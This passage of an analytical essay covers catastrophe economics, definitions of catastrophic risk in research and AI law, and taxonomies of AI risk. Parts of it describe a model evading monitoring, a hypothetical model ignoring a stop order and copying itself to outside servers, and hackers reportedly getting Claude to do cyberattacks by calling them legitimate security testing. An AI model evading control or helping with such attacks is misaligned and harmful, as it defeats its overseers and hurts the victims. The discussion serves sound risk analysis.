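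Weitzman's climate example gave a 5% chance that temperatures would eventually rise by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, estimates he described as extremely crude. They now look too high, since the UN's climate panel concluded in 2021 that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming. But his argument doesn't depend on those numbers, because it is about how little anyone can learn about extremes from experience.

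### Nordhaus's reply

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are too limited to cover many kinds of uncertainty. He developed this argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

Nordhaus objects to treating zero consumption as infinitely bad. If it were, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 followed by a million zeros. No society behaves like this, and none could, because countless other dangers have equally tiny probabilities.

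A heavy tail isn't enough to make the average infinite either. The tail exponent has to be larger than η for the average to be finite. Suppose economic collapses are sorted into groups, each of which leaves people with a tenth as much money as the one before. If η is 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much in each successive group. With a tail exponent of 3, each group is a thousandth as likely as the one before, so it contributes a tenth as much to the average, which is therefore finite. With an exponent of 1, each group is a tenth as likely and contributes ten times as much, so the average is infinite.

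Nordhaus estimated the exponent from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1% of ten-year periods, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. The exponent was about 4.2 for all large declines. He concludes that with an exponent of 3, the result would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find. But his exponent describes how often losses exceed a given size, and for that kind of exponent the threshold for η is 3. For the worst collapses alone, the estimate was only about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, so the exponent may not exceed Weitzman's value of 2 for η.

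The historical evidence is therefore against an infinite expected loss, but by a smaller margin than Nordhaus suggests. National collapses are an imperfect guide to a global one, because people in a ruined country can still trade with neighbouring countries or flee to them.

Nordhaus also uses Antarctic ice cores to put an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A firm limit on temperature would keep the theorem from applying if the damage at each temperature were known. Weitzman had anticipated this reply and argued that even with a maximum temperature, nobody could say how bad life would be at that temperature.

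More fundamentally, the theorem can't help choose a policy if cutting emissions still leaves some chance of unlimited loss, because the expected loss is then infinite with or without the cuts. Nordhaus points out that the theorem doesn't include policies. For example, an asteroid strike that nobody could prevent might dominate the expected loss, but it would give no reason to prefer one policy to another.

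He suggests a practical test, using the example of how far from an earthquake fault people may build. Planners might first consider only earthquakes that happen once a century and require a distance of 100 metres. They could then add earthquakes that happen once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years and so on. If the required distance levels off, ordinary analysis works, although rare earthquakes may greatly affect the answer. If the distance keeps growing, there is no best policy. The test also makes sense for other catastrophes, because it shows whether the answer depends on where the analyst set the cutoff for rare events.

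Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technical details. The reply does not refute his simple idea that an analyst must not leave out extreme outcomes just because their probabilities are uncertain. But that idea calls for a more careful use of expected utility rather than a different decision rule.

### Choosing by the worst case

When people know only that a catastrophe is possible, they might choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule, called maximin, ignores probabilities. Applied without restriction, it can fail to guide even everyday choices, since a person could be killed by traffic outside or by a collapsing roof at home.

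The philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricted the rule in a 2006 article, *A Core Precautionary Principle*. He borrowed three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice, and added a fourth:

1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to give them little weight.
2. They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
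3. The other options could have outcomes that are unacceptable.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic possibilities.

Suppose a town can switch to a cheaper chemical for treating its water. The change would save each household a few dollars a year, but early tests suggest that the new chemical might cause serious illness, and nobody can say how likely this is. All four conditions hold, so the town should keep its current chemical. If the savings would instead pay for the region's only hospital, the second condition fails and maximin no longer applies.

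Gardiner's conditions do not support a general preference for eliminating B over A. The thought experiment fails the first condition because its probabilities are known. Even if B's probability were unknown, eliminating B instead of A would let 100 people die every year, and saving them is not a trivial gain. The rule is useful mainly where caution sacrifices little, and in those cases maximizing expected utility would often lead to caution too.

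*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, disputes that any single rule can capture what people mean by precaution. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation and argues that they cannot be ranked from weak to strong. A ship's captain in fog may slow down, post a lookout and stay further from the coast without first deciding which outcome is worst. This objection weakens the claim that Gardiner has found the essence of precaution, but his conditions could still identify cases in which maximin is reasonable.

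Worst-case reasoning can apply even when the probabilities are known. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes disliking unknown probabilities from giving worse outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are exact. She argues that the second is a better basis for precaution. It would justify treating B as worse than A. If a government gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster the weight of a 1 in 5,000 chance, it would treat B as equal to 200 certain deaths a year and eliminate it before A.

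Giving catastrophic risks extra weight can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose there were 10,000 independent risks like B, so that about one of them struck every year. A government that doubled their weight might spend money to prevent the resulting million deaths when the same money could have saved 1.5 million people from everyday hazards. Extra caution is easier to defend for a single disaster that would leave nobody able to recover, because there would be no later years to balance the loss.

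### Precautions that could cause catastrophes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects to strong versions of precaution, which would regulate an activity even without evidence that it is likely to do much harm. He calls them "literally paralyzing" because regulating, doing nothing and every option in between create risks. For example, Germany's closure of its nuclear plants after Fukushima added to air pollution.

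Three years later, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defended a narrower rule, that it makes sense to take precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible. He gave three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians may delay without good reason if they would have to pay now for benefits in the distant future. And a risk with known probabilities differs from one without them.

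Only the last of these is a reason to abandon expected value. The others are reasons to calculate it properly and act on the result. A finance minister who ignores B because it probably won't happen before the next election is making a mistake, not following a rival theory of rational choice, and a legal duty to prepare for rare disasters might correct it.

Sunstein's narrower principle still faces a version of his own objection, since a precaution against one catastrophe can risk causing another. Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This might prevent the worst effects of global warming, but it might also disrupt the monsoon rains that hundreds of millions of people depend on for food. If a war later stopped the spraying, much of the warming it had prevented could occur within a decade or two.

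Requiring outcomes to be realistic removes fanciful objections to maximin, such as that installing a smoke alarm might start a nuclear war. It doesn't help when both options carry a realistic danger of disaster. Maximin would then recommend whichever option has the slightly less severe worst case, even if that disaster were a thousand times more likely than the other. To avoid this, a government has to compare the probabilities at least roughly, which a worst-case rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

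Stefánsson considers two other options for a government facing a possible catastrophe, which are to wait for better evidence or to choose a policy it can reverse. The government could, for example, pay for research on reflective particles without spraying any, and cut emissions in the meantime. But waiting is also risky if the ice sheets are already melting, so deciding to wait still requires some judgement of how likely the disaster is and how soon it might come.

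## How research and law define catastrophic risk

A special rule for catastrophes needs a definition of catastrophe, and published thresholds differ widely. AI laws in three American states, written to make companies plan and report, use a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured. Many researchers who study global catastrophes use a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people today, to define their field.

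### From ten million deaths to extinction

The best-known figures come from *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. They wrote that an event would count as a global catastrophe if it killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion. Sundaram and Mani call these figures relatively arbitrary, but Bostrom and Ćirković did not intend them as a sharp cut-off. They said 10,000 deaths would be too few and left everything in between vague.

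In 2016 a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the loss of 10% of the world's population. Luke Kemp and colleagues raised the threshold to 25% in 2022, and also required severe disruption of critical systems such as food within years or decades. They wanted to separate catastrophes that humanity has never experienced from those it has, and suggested calling a loss of 10% "global decimation".

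Definitions of existential risk don't set a minimum death toll. In 2002 Nick Bostrom defined it as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2020 Toby Ord defined it as the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might meet either definition without reducing the population.

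Bostrom later placed these categories on a grid. One axis is scope, which runs from personal through local and global to pan-generational (affecting all future generations). The other is severity, which runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, with "hellish" beyond that. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide in one country is local and crushing, and human extinction is pan-generational and crushing. Global catastrophic risks lie a step or two below existential ones. Bostrom includes ageing among them because it kills people everywhere. Sundaram and Mani call this controversial, but it follows from the grid, which measures how far harm spreads and how bad it is, not how fast it arrives.

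### Three pandemics against the lines

Applying the numerical lines to three famous pandemics gives different answers:

| Pandemic | Deaths | Share of humanity at the time | 10 million deaths | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 7 million reported, up to 20 million estimated | 0.1% to 0.3% | depends on the count | no | no |
| 1918 influenza | 50 to 100 million | 2.7% to 5.4% | yes | no | no |
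| Black Death | 27 to 40 million in Europe alone | 7% to 10%, counting only Europe | yes | probably close | no |

Covid-19 qualifies as a global catastrophe by its economic cost, whichever estimate of the death toll one accepts. In 2022 the International Monetary Fund projected that the pandemic would reduce world output by a total of about $13.8 trillion by 2024.

Sundaram and Mani cite estimates that the Black Death killed more than half of the world's population, but that share is plausible only for Europe. Europe had perhaps 80 million of the world's 400 million people. If a third to a half of Europeans died, that was 7% to 10% of humanity. Deaths in the Middle East and elsewhere may well have pushed the total above 10%.

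A fixed threshold for the number of deaths becomes a smaller percentage of humanity as the population grows. A hundred million deaths were 5.4% of humanity in 1918 but would be about 1.2% today. A fixed threshold makes sense for someone who thinks a death matters equally however many other people are alive. A percentage threshold is more useful for judging whether the survivors could keep farms, hospitals and governments running.

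These thresholds have no legal force, but they influence what researchers study and what funders pay for. A higher threshold leaves fewer past events to learn from. No pandemic in the table meets the 25% threshold, so researchers who use it have to rely on models and smaller disasters.

### Parfit's two wars

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that extinction is far worse than even the largest catastrophe with survivors. He asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the war with survivors, though he thought most people would believe the opposite.

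Parfit was counting what extinction would prevent as well as the deaths. With today's population of about 8.2 billion, the war with survivors would kill about 8.1 billion people and the other would kill 82 million more, so the death tolls alone don't support him. But if humanity could last another million years, with 100 million births a year, 100 trillion more people would be born, about 12,000 times as many as are alive now. Parfit thought that people who cared less about the sum of happiness might still agree with him, because extinction would end science, the arts and moral progress when they had barely begun.

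Some philosophers object that a person who is never born loses nothing. If they are right, extinction adds 82 million deaths and ruins whatever the victims hoped to leave behind, which is terrible but no worse in kind than the earlier deaths. But most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child who would feel only pain, even though that child doesn't exist yet and nobody else would suffer. It is hard to explain why a future person's misery should matter when deciding whether to create her if her happiness should not.

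Parfit's comparison also assumes that the survivors would recover. Eighty-two million people is roughly the population of the world three thousand years ago, but these survivors would be living among ruins. If there were a 10% chance that they never rebuilt, the war with survivors would carry a tenth of the expected long-term loss from extinction. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg call the likelihood of such a permanent loss "an open and important question". Whether a catastrophe is also existential can therefore depend on a forecast of the survivors' recovery as well as on the death toll.

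In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess about public opinion, using a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity instead of Parfit's 99%. Most of the British and American participants thought extinction should be prevented, but only a minority thought it uniquely bad. More agreed with Parfit when the researchers told them to consider the long-term consequences, so many people may not have been thinking about future generations.

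The disagreement affects which measures are worth funding. A shelter that could keep 5,000 people alive for ten years would be a poor way to reduce the death toll, because the same money spent on vaccines or mosquito nets would probably save far more people. But if those 5,000 could restart civilisation, the shelter might be one of the best investments available. For anyone who gives weight to future generations, extinction therefore belongs in its own category, because it justifies measures that no ordinary death toll would. The 10% and 25% thresholds don't mark a comparable change.

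### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has a much lower line. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an archive of AI laws, "catastrophic risk" means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. They are the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of the following:

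1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere, risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

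New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same words. New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) contains the final version of the RAISE Act, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's Senate Bill 315 became the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three definitions "virtually identical".

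The legal definition of catastrophic risk mostly determines what companies must plan for and disclose. A company that finds such a risk in its model does not automatically have to withdraw it. In California, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when it releases a new model, a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. The developer sets its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

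The threshold is low partly because its consequences are mild. A California State Assembly analysis describes the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also calls the earlier bill stricter. New York's law changed in a similar way. The version its legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The final version halved the threshold and dropped the ban.

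Companies must also report some events that are far below the threshold for catastrophic risk. California, New York and Illinois all count it as a "critical safety incident" if a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured. They also count some cases in which nobody is hurt, such as when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. California generally gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Illinois will also require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028.

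### Definitions without a death toll

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that use the models. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths.

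"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever a better model appears. A model could fall behind newer ones without becoming any less dangerous. To reduce the uncertainty, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations (Sayssa, 2025, *Systemic risk*), a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate models individually, and says that autonomy and the use of tools can be decisive.

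Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents, which can involve a single death, serious damage to the environment or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. EU law therefore covers harms that would not meet California's definition, but it gives companies less guidance about how much harm is "significant".

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 also sets no numerical threshold. It requires federal officials to assess risks that could seriously harm human civilisation and to account for them in national emergency planning.

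AI companies have set their own thresholds. Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 used similar figures to define "severe harm", but counted grave injuries as well as deaths. It required safeguards before release for models that could make existing routes to such harm much easier, and during development for models that could open up entirely new routes. Google DeepMind's framework, first published in 2024, described dangerous capabilities without specifying a number of deaths.

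The company figures are much higher than those in the state laws. A company that planned only for accidents that killed thousands could miss one that killed 500, ten times the legal threshold.

| Origin of the line | Where it lies | What it is meant to trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion is clearly enough | research and public attention |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2016 | 10% of humanity | research on global catastrophes |
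| Kemp and colleagues, 2022 | 25% of humanity, with severe disruption of critical systems | research on unprecedented catastrophes |
| Existential risk (Bostrom, Ord) | extinction or permanent loss of potential | priority for humanity's long-term future |
| California, New York and Illinois | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property losses, in one incident of a listed kind | safety plans, risk assessments and reports |
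| EU AI Act | no number, but a "significant impact" that can spread at scale | risk management and incident reports |
| Anthropic, 2023 | thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples | stronger security and safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | safeguards before release or during development |

### How an asteroid becomes a catastrophe

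Other researchers define catastrophe by the failure of systems rather than by a numerical threshold. Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh proposed in 2014 that a global catastrophe is an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. Quarantelli's criterion for a catastrophe is that the organisations which should respond can no longer do so. Sundaram and Mani find Baum and Handoh's definition more meaningful than one based on a death toll, though they note that it does not cover long-term effects.

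The definition can be hard to apply. Covid-19 probably did not exceed the system's resilience, since trade and travel recovered within a few years. Europe's population took well over a century to recover from the Black Death, but its kingdoms and its Church survived, and wages rose because workers were scarce. Whether medieval Europe ended up in a worse state depends on which of these outcomes one considers and over what period.

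Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, break a catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit the damage. One of their examples is an asteroid impact. Suppose that astronomers find an asteroid 10 kilometres wide a year before it will hit the Earth:

1. Prevention fails, because nobody can deflect it. The asteroid that NASA moved in 2022 was about 160 metres wide, so this one would have roughly 250,000 times the volume.
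2. The impact throws up dust, and winds carry it around the world.
3. The dust blocks sunlight and crops fail for several years. The critical system is the food supply, because the world's grain stores would last only for months.

The asteroid would do terrible damage wherever it landed, but most of the world's population would die only if all three steps occurred. Different hazards can share some of these steps. A huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could also block sunlight, so a method of producing food without it would help against all three hazards, while deflecting asteroids would help against only one. Listing hazards by origin would group the asteroid and the volcano as natural and make their connection with nuclear war easier to miss.

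Avin and colleagues still use a threshold in their scheme. They call a system critical if disturbing it "beyond a certain limit" could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Someone has to find that limit, but a food scientist, for example, can estimate how much sunlight wheat needs. That estimate is easier to defend than a threshold set at a round percentage of humanity.

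Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask what could stop an event at each stage on the way to extinction. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction.

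An asteroid of this size hits the Earth about once every 100 million years, so c is about one in a million per century. Suppose e is 0.1 and g is 0.95, because there would be almost no time to respond between the impact and the global damage. Then p is about 1 in 10 million. Lowering g by 0.1 would reduce p by only about a tenth, while lowering e by 0.1 would reduce p to zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing proportional changes, since halving any one of the three numbers halves p. For asteroids, they recommend spending on detection, deflection and food rather than on a response.

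A virus that terrorists release starts small, so health officials may be able to contain it if they notice it in the first few weeks. That might greatly reduce g, the chance that it spreads worldwide. If it spreads everywhere, isolated communities could still keep e, the chance that it kills everyone, low. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that with a large enough budget, it is usually best to strengthen all three layers of defence (prevention, response and resilience), because each becomes more expensive to improve once the easy measures are in place.

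The formula treats one risk at a time, but one disaster can weaken the defences against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the Tenerife runway collision. The airport was crowded because terrorists had attacked another airport, and the congestion kept planes off the normal taxiing routes. Similarly, a war that killed far fewer than 10% of humanity could make governments too hostile to each other to cooperate against the next pandemic. Researchers therefore have reason to study events below their own thresholds.

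Sundaram and Mani also describe a 2025 framework by Arnscheidt and colleagues, who emphasise that many hazards emerge within the global system of trade, politics and technology. Nuclear weapons, for example, exist because governments fear one another, and companies extract fossil fuels because people buy them. The framework also includes amplification, in which the system makes the initial damage much worse, as when a single container ship ran aground in the Suez Canal in 2021 and held up billions of dollars of trade for six days.

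Its last element is latent risk, which exists now but would become active only under certain future conditions. For example, a country whose farmers can work only with diesel tractors may be safe until a war cuts off its fuel. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues instead use the term for harm that many people cause unknowingly, as builders did with asbestos.

Preventing hazards that emerge within the system means changing the incentives of governments and companies. This is harder than tracking an asteroid, because those who would have to prevent the harm may be profiting from the hazard. Attributing a risk to "the system" can also make it seem that nobody in particular is responsible, although a regulator still needs to identify a specific company.

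### What a number gains and loses

The main advantage of a numerical threshold is that people who agree on little else can check whether an event meets it. After an accident, a court can count the dead far more easily than it can decide whether the event exceeded the resilience of the global human system. Companies can also know in advance what the law requires them to consider.

A numerical threshold is less of an advantage in the American state laws, because they apply it to a risk, and future deaths can't be counted. Two engineers could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it poses a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing more than 50 people, because the laws don't say how likely a material risk has to be. Britain's benchmark for industrial sites also uses 50 deaths, but it specifies a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000, so an inspector can compare the company's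 estimate with that figure.

Outsiders can more easily check the numbers that determine which companies the laws cover, such as revenue and, with access to company records, computing power. California's law requires a state department to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine the law's coverage, every year and to consider whether outsiders can verify them. The law does not include "catastrophic risk" in the list of definitions to be reviewed.

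A threshold can also exclude harm that is spread over many places. Suppose a model helps a criminal group make a chemical weapon, and the group kills 40 people in each of 100 towns. None of the attacks would reach the threshold if a court treated each as a separate incident, but as a single incident they would have killed 4,000 people, 80 times the threshold. The laws do not define "single incident", so the result would depend on the judge. They would clearly exclude the harm from a model that gave millions of people slightly wrong medical advice, even if thousands of them died early, because no single incident would connect the deaths.

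Slow harm is also hard for researchers to classify. Sundaram and Mani point out that a widely used definition of global catastrophic biological risk requires a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster". AIDS has killed more than 40 million people since 1981, four times the figure Bostrom and Ćirković gave. Air pollution kills 10 million people in about a year and a half. Whether either is a catastrophe depends on how long an event can last, which most definitions don't specify. An AI catastrophe that developed gradually would be equally hard to classify.

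Lawmakers could count all the deaths from a common cause over a fixed period, such as ten years. That would cover the attacks on the 100 towns and might cover the medical advice. But a numerical threshold helps less with enforcement when the harm is more dispersed, because a court would have to decide which deaths the model had caused. For the medical advice, it would probably have only statistics to go on.

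It would be better for laws to use numbers only where someone can check them, and descriptions elsewhere. Computing power and revenue can determine which companies have duties, and a death or a loss of control can determine when they must report. The duty to look for danger beforehand should be broader, as it is in the EU, because a company required to look only for single incidents with at least 51 victims has no legal reason to look for harms that develop more slowly.

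## What origin and other traits add to the analysis of AI risk

A company that has to check its AI models for dangers needs a list of what to look for. Researchers have written dozens of such lists, most of which sort risks by origin, kind of harm, or traits such as intent. These categories, like those for flood and chemical risks, should be judged by whether they help people predict something or decide what to do.

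### Three ways to sort AI risks

The best-known scheme is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks are effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. Malfunctions roughly correspond to what an emergency agency would call technological risks, and systemic risks to societal ones. Malicious use is a mixture, because a person intends the harm but relies on the model for some of the skill.

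Sources use the word "systemic" differently, which can cause confusion. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act lists four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues classify none of the four as systemic. The 2026 edition of their report covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition discussed.

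In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), a group led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to combine the existing lists. They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and classified them by cause and by type of harm. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it came before or after the system's release. This suggests who should fix the problem. The second taxonomy divides harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains, which suggests who is affected. If a chatbot leaked a patient's medical history, the first taxonomy would class the leak as an unintentional harm by an AI system after release, and the second would class it as a breach of privacy.

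Slattery and colleagues found that 42% of the risks in the lists were attributed to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. In the same lists, 62% of the risks were described as occurring after release and 13% before it. These percentages measure how often authors mention risks, so a risk that appears in twenty lists counts twenty times and a neglected one may not count at all. The repository does not record how likely or severe any risk is, or how risks affect one another.

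Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk by seven traits instead of putting it in one box. Five of them separate the cases that matter most here:

| Trait | Chemical, biological or nuclear attack | Cyberattack | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm intended? | yes | yes | varies | no |
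| Does the AI succeed at something harmful, or fail at something useful? | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | unclear |
| Who acts? | humans | varies | AI | varies |
| One AI system or many? | one | one | one | many |
| Is the path to harm direct? | yes | yes | yes | no, it involves feedback |

"Unclear" appears because Chin's detailed profile and summary conflict. The other two traits are whether the harm reaches outsiders and whether it comes directly from the AI or from people's reactions to it.

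Chin's approach is useful because it attaches precautions to the traits. For example, Chin pairs intentional harm with checks on who the customers are, and unintentional harm with studying the causes of incidents. But some of the ratings are hard to defend. Chin rates the harm from biological weapons as "internalized", meaning that it falls mostly on people directly involved in the activity, although the victims of an epidemic would mostly be strangers to the attacker.

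### Where official registers put AI

Britain separates acute risks, events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which cause harm over years. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, covers acute risks. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register has 95 entries, and AI is a chronic risk that can make some of them worse, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. A new entry, "digital resilience failure", draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from one security company crashed about 8.5 million computers.

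The main official account of AI is in the UK Government's 2025 *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks. It puts AI under "Technology and cyber security" and links it to two acute risks, cyberattacks and attacks with weapons of mass destruction.

How officials assess a risk depends on whether they class it as acute or chronic. They score each acute risk separately for likelihood and impact. For chronic risks they use workshops and scenarios, because they consider probabilities less useful for slow changes that affect many systems. This approach makes sense for the effect of AI on jobs. But if a model escaped its developer's control and suddenly shut down a power grid, that would be an acute event by the government's definition.

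In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next national register would include loss of control. He replied that the science department's separate AI risk register already included it (Jarvis 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), but he didn't say whether the national register would too. The answer matters to local emergency planners because they work from the national register.

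The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks into five categories (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological) and lists "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as technological. Experts surveyed for the report ranked AI 30th over the next two years but fifth over the next ten, which the World Economic Forum calls the largest rise of any risk. One explanation it offers for the low short-term rank is that respondents counted AI as part of other risks, such as war or misinformation. If so, AI's rank depends partly on how the survey divided risks into separate items. Misinformation, much of which AI now writes, ranked second over two years.

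The World Economic Forum also treats "technological acceleration" as a "structural force", something that changes the speed and spread of risks without being a risk itself. AI fits that description at least as well as it fits on the list of risks.

Some of these headings do not affect how a risk is handled. The forum classes misinformation as technological and the British government classes it as societal, but a health agency would correct a false rumour about vaccines the same way under either heading.

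### An AI-assisted cyberattack

Four cases show how much the categories help. The last column uses Klinke and Renn's classes, in which Cyclops means great damage of uncertain probability, Pythia means that both the damage and its probability are uncertain, and Cassandra means severe, likely harm that comes after a delay.

| Case | Origin | Who can act | Record for estimating the odds | Nearest class |
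|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattack | mixed | AI companies, software makers, targets, police | long, but attackers keep changing | Cyclops |
| Loss of control over a model | mostly technological | the developer, then governments and cloud companies | none for the full event | Pythia |
| Gradual dependence on AI | mostly societal | each institution, and its regulator | partial, from older computer systems | Cassandra, loosely |
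| Pandemic that AI affects | natural or deliberate | health agencies, laboratories, AI companies | long for natural outbreaks, short for engineered ones | Cyclops |

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations. They told the model it was doing legitimate security testing. It then did 80% to 90% of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Treating this as a technological risk might lead people to make models harder to fool, and treating it as a societal one might lead them to diplomacy and policing, but either way they would miss the flaws in the victims' software that let the hackers in. The label "mixed" is accurate but doesn't help anyone decide where to begin, so a list of the people who could have stopped the attack is more useful.

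Insurers and police have decades of records on ordinary cyberattacks, which a hospital can use to estimate its chance of being hit. These records are less useful for estimating the risk of the largest attacks. Chin gives the historical example of Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that reportedly wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. If AI lets a small gang do what once took two governments, the past frequency of such attacks will be too low an estimate of their future frequency.

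A severe attack therefore belongs with the Cyclops risks, for which Klinke and Renn's first priority is to find out the probability. That advice suits earthquakes better than cyberattacks, because hackers will have better AI models by the time anyone has collected ten years of data. For cyberattacks it makes more sense to start with the later priorities, preventing surprises and planning for emergencies, which for a hospital means keeping backups that an intruder can't reach.

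### Loss of control over a model

Suppose a company's model ignores an order to stop, copies itself to outside servers and keeps working there. The fault would lie in how the company trained the model, so the origin is mostly technological. But the company might have released it early because a rival was about to launch, which is a societal cause. Here the origin does help show who should act. The developer can test and restrict the model before release, but after that cloud companies and governments would have to find the copies.

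There is no record of such an event from which to estimate the odds, and because the technology is so young, humanity's survival so far is almost no evidence that it is safe. Estimates therefore rely mainly on tests. If a model never tries to escape in 1,000 independent tests, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence limit. A model that does a million tasks a day could then make up to 3,000 attempts a day. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the laboratory. More tests of the same kind would not confirm that, since Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use.

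Loss of control fits best in the Pythia class, because nobody can estimate its probability or the extent of the damage with much confidence. For Pythia risks, Klinke and Renn advise restricting the hazard to certain places or times while researchers learn more. For an AI model, that could mean running it only on closed networks. Someone who takes human extinction as the known worst case would choose Cyclops instead and prioritize research on its probability.

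The choice of class therefore changes what the developer does next month, but it can't settle the underlying disagreement. A third class, Pandora, covers harm that persists and spreads. It fits a company that plans to publish its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded copies.

### A fault that spreads like a social habit

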